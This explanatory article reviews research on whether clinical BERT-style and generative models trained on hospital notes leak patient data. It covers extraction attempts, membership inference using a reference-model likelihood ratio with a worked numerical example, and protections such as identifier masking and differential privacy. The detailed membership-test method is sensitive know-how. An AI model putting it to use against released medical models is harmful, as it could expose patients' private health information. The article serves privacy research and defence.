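The study by Lehman and colleagues is good evidence that simple methods don't recover patients' conditions from a BERT trained on notes like these, but much weaker evidence that such a model is safe to publish. The rarity of names made memorisation harder, and so did the masking. The researchers prepared three masked copies of the text and reused them throughout training. With 15% of words hidden in each copy, a name that appeared once had a 61% chance ($0.85^3$) of never being hidden, in which case the model never had to predict it. Training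 that hides different words on every pass, as RoBERTa's does, offers no such protection. The researchers themselves advised releasing only models trained on fully de-identified text.

### Was this note in the training set?

A year later, Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022) ran membership tests on the same models in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*. The simplest such test classifies a text as training data if the model's masked loss on it is low. But the loss also depends on how predictable the text is. A routine phrase such as "no acute distress" has a low loss whether or not the model trained on the note containing it, while an unusual passage can have a high loss even if the model trained on it.

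Mireshghallah and colleagues corrected for this with a reference model that had not trained on the notes. The test asks how much better the adapted model predicts the text than the reference does:

$$L(s) = \log\frac{p(s;\theta_R)}{p(s;\theta)} = E(s;\theta) - E(s;\theta_R) + \text{constant}$$

Here $s$ is the text, $\theta$ is the adapted model and $\theta_R$ is the reference model. The energy $E$ is the masked loss summed over the hidden tokens and averaged over several random choices of which tokens to hide. The constant is the same for every text, so it can be ignored. A low $L$ suggests that $s$ was in the training data.

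Suppose two passages each have two hidden words, and the models give the correct words these probabilities:

| Passage | Adapted model | Reference model | $E$, adapted | $E$, reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual, in the training set | 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.01 and 0.05 | 3.91 | 7.60 | −3.69 |
| Routine, not in the training set | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.61 | −0.41 |

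Judged by loss alone, the routine passage looks more familiar, because 1.20 is lower than 3.91. Comparing the adapted model with the reference reverses this order, because the adapted model makes the unusual pair of words 40 times as likely as the reference does, but the routine pair only 1.5 times as likely. With a threshold of −2, the test correctly picks out the unusual passage. In practice, testers set the threshold using texts they know were not in the training set, so that only a chosen share of those texts is wrongly identified as training text.

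For the real test, Mireshghallah and colleagues mixed passages from the training notes with an equal number from 89 patients whose notes the model had not seen:

| Test | AUC | Training passages found with 10% false alarms | With 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.662 | 15.6% | 1.1% |
| Comparison with a reference | 0.900 | 79.2% | 60.4% |

This overturned the view that masked models memorise too little to detect. When the researchers combined the evidence from all of a patient's passages, the AUC rose to 0.992. However, the comparison group had only 89 patients, and redrawing the training passages ten times didn't enlarge it.

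The even mix may also make the test look more useful to an attacker than it is. If only ten of 1,000 candidate passages had been in the training set, the stricter threshold would correctly flag about six and wrongly flag about ten, while the looser one would wrongly flag about 99.

The main reference model was a BERT trained further on PubMed text, and replacing it with plain BERT lowered the AUC only to 0.883. This is a privacy concern for continued pretraining, because an attacker can use the public checkpoint that a hospital started from as the reference model.

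The study is less convincing on whether names make notes easier to recognise. The AUC rose to 0.960 for the model trained with a name in front of every sentence, but the passages from outside the training set had no names in front of them, so the increase may be due to this difference in format.

### Why recognition is easier than recovery

The two studies used the same models, so differences in training can't explain why extraction mostly failed and membership tests succeeded. Extraction requires much more information, because it has to pick the right name or diagnosis out of thousands of possibilities. A membership test needs only a yes or no, and it can add up small traces from every word of a text the tester already has.

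In the worked example, training made the unusual pair of words 40 times as likely, which is more than enough for recognition. But the adapted model gives the pair a probability of only 2%, so someone who didn't know the words would probably see more common ones at the top of the model's predictions. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) supports this account with evidence from next-word models, in which signs of memorisation were strongest where the model's top guess was wrong.

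In *Using Membership Inference Attacks to Evaluate Privacy-Preserving Language Modeling Fails for Pseudonymizing Data*, Vakili and Dalianis (2023) showed that the membership test depends little on names. They took training sentences that contained names, replaced every name with another, and repeated the test on the same clinical BERT. The AUC fell only from 0.882 to 0.865. The test still detected the sentences, although the model had never been trained on them with those names.

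A high membership score therefore doesn't mean that a model will reveal who the patients in its training data are. The score also can't show whether removing names has helped, even though a model can't leak names it never saw. Vakili and Dalianis add that, as of 2023, nobody had extracted training data from a BERT model. But membership alone can be sensitive, since it could reveal, for example, that someone had visited a particular group of clinics.

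### Small collections and many passes

Hospitals may have much less text than MIMIC-III contains. Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025), in *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, continued the masked training of three encoders on 928 discharge summaries with realistic invented identifiers. They counted names, other direct identifiers, and any word that appeared in only one patient's records. These single-patient words made up about 60% of the distinct words in the collection, so removing names leaves many words that could identify a patient.

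RoBERTa-large had predicted about 3% of the identifiers at least once after four passes, and 8% after 32 passes. It most often predicted the identifiers that the training text repeated most. This test is closer to extraction than a membership test is, but the researchers already had the notes, and they counted a prediction even if it appeared in the wrong place.

They compared ordinary training with two precautions. One replaced direct identifiers with "X". The other left all identifiers in the text but never hid them, so the model could use them as context without learning to predict them. These are the percentages of training patients that a membership test found with 1% false alarms:

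| Masked training | BERT-base | DistilRoBERTa | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.9 | 13.3 | 31.1 |
| Direct identifiers replaced | 15.3 | 8.3 | 26.6 |
| Identifiers never hidden | 1.7 | 3.1 | 2.3 |

Replacing names did little, and for BERT the result was slightly worse than with no precaution. Never masking identifiers during training seems to work very well, but the test favours this method because it scores each patient by how many of their unique words the model predicts, and the method avoids training the model to predict those words. Comparing the model with a reference model over the whole note might still identify the patient.

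Boutet and colleagues also tried differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise to each update. It offers a mathematical guarantee that the other precautions lack, but it reduced RoBERTa-large's accuracy at predicting hidden words to about 50%, compared with roughly 80% for the other methods.

Masked training does not by itself prevent memorisation. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, Shailesh K (2026) tested models that generate text by filling in masks step by step. A membership test based mainly on the models' loss at several masking rates reached an average AUC of 0.878.

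Extraction is a more immediate danger in next-word models. Ronaghi and colleagues continued training Qwen3.5-9B, a generative model with about 80 times as many weights as BERT-base, on 378,035 notes that still identified the patients. They then gave it a patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and clinic, and asked it to write a note. In 95.9% of cases, the note contained a passage copied from that patient's records. The generated notes also revealed sensitive diagnoses, with an AUC of 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. When given only facts that an acquaintance might know, such as age and occupation, the model did no better than chance.

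Copied text isn't always private, and 36% of the matching tokens came from standard templates. Even so, this is a much more serious leak than anything Lehman and colleagues found. The next-word objective probably contributed, since it trains a model to continue a note from its opening details. But the model was also far larger and its notes contained real identifiers, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

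### What happens when groups release the weights

Nobody appears to have published an extraction or membership test on a clinical ModernBERT. The older results may not carry over, because Sounack and colleagues trained on much longer passages than Lehman and colleagues, whose models took at most 512 tokens at a time. A longer passage can hold a whole note, which gives the model more detail to associate with one patient. A membership test would be easy to run, because plain ModernBERT could serve as the reference.

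The main protection for these models is that their developers trained them on de-identified notes, which greatly reduces the harm a leak could do. Even so, the rules for sharing such models are stricter than common practice. PhysioNet, which distributes the notes, tells researchers in its *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) to treat any model derived from the notes as sensitive and to share it under the same agreement as the data. Yet anyone can download BioClinical ModernBERT, and its *BioClinical-ModernBERT-checkpoints* page on Hugging Face lists the training checkpoints under the permissive MIT licence. Two of the model's developers helped to create MIMIC, so they are unlikely to have overlooked the issue and may have judged the risk to be low.

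The restrictions on the notes are tighter. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) says researchers may not give third parties access to the data, and outside AI services must not retain it. Some developers apply similar controls to model weights. One health-records model on Hugging Face is available only to people who accept a data licence and prove they have completed a course on research with human data.

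European law may demand more than de-identification. According to Boutet and colleagues' summary of a 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, developers can't assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. They must show that the chance of it revealing personal information is insignificant, considering all the means someone might reasonably use. Boutet and colleagues conclude that even their protected encoders would fall short, because they started from general models already trained on text containing personal data.
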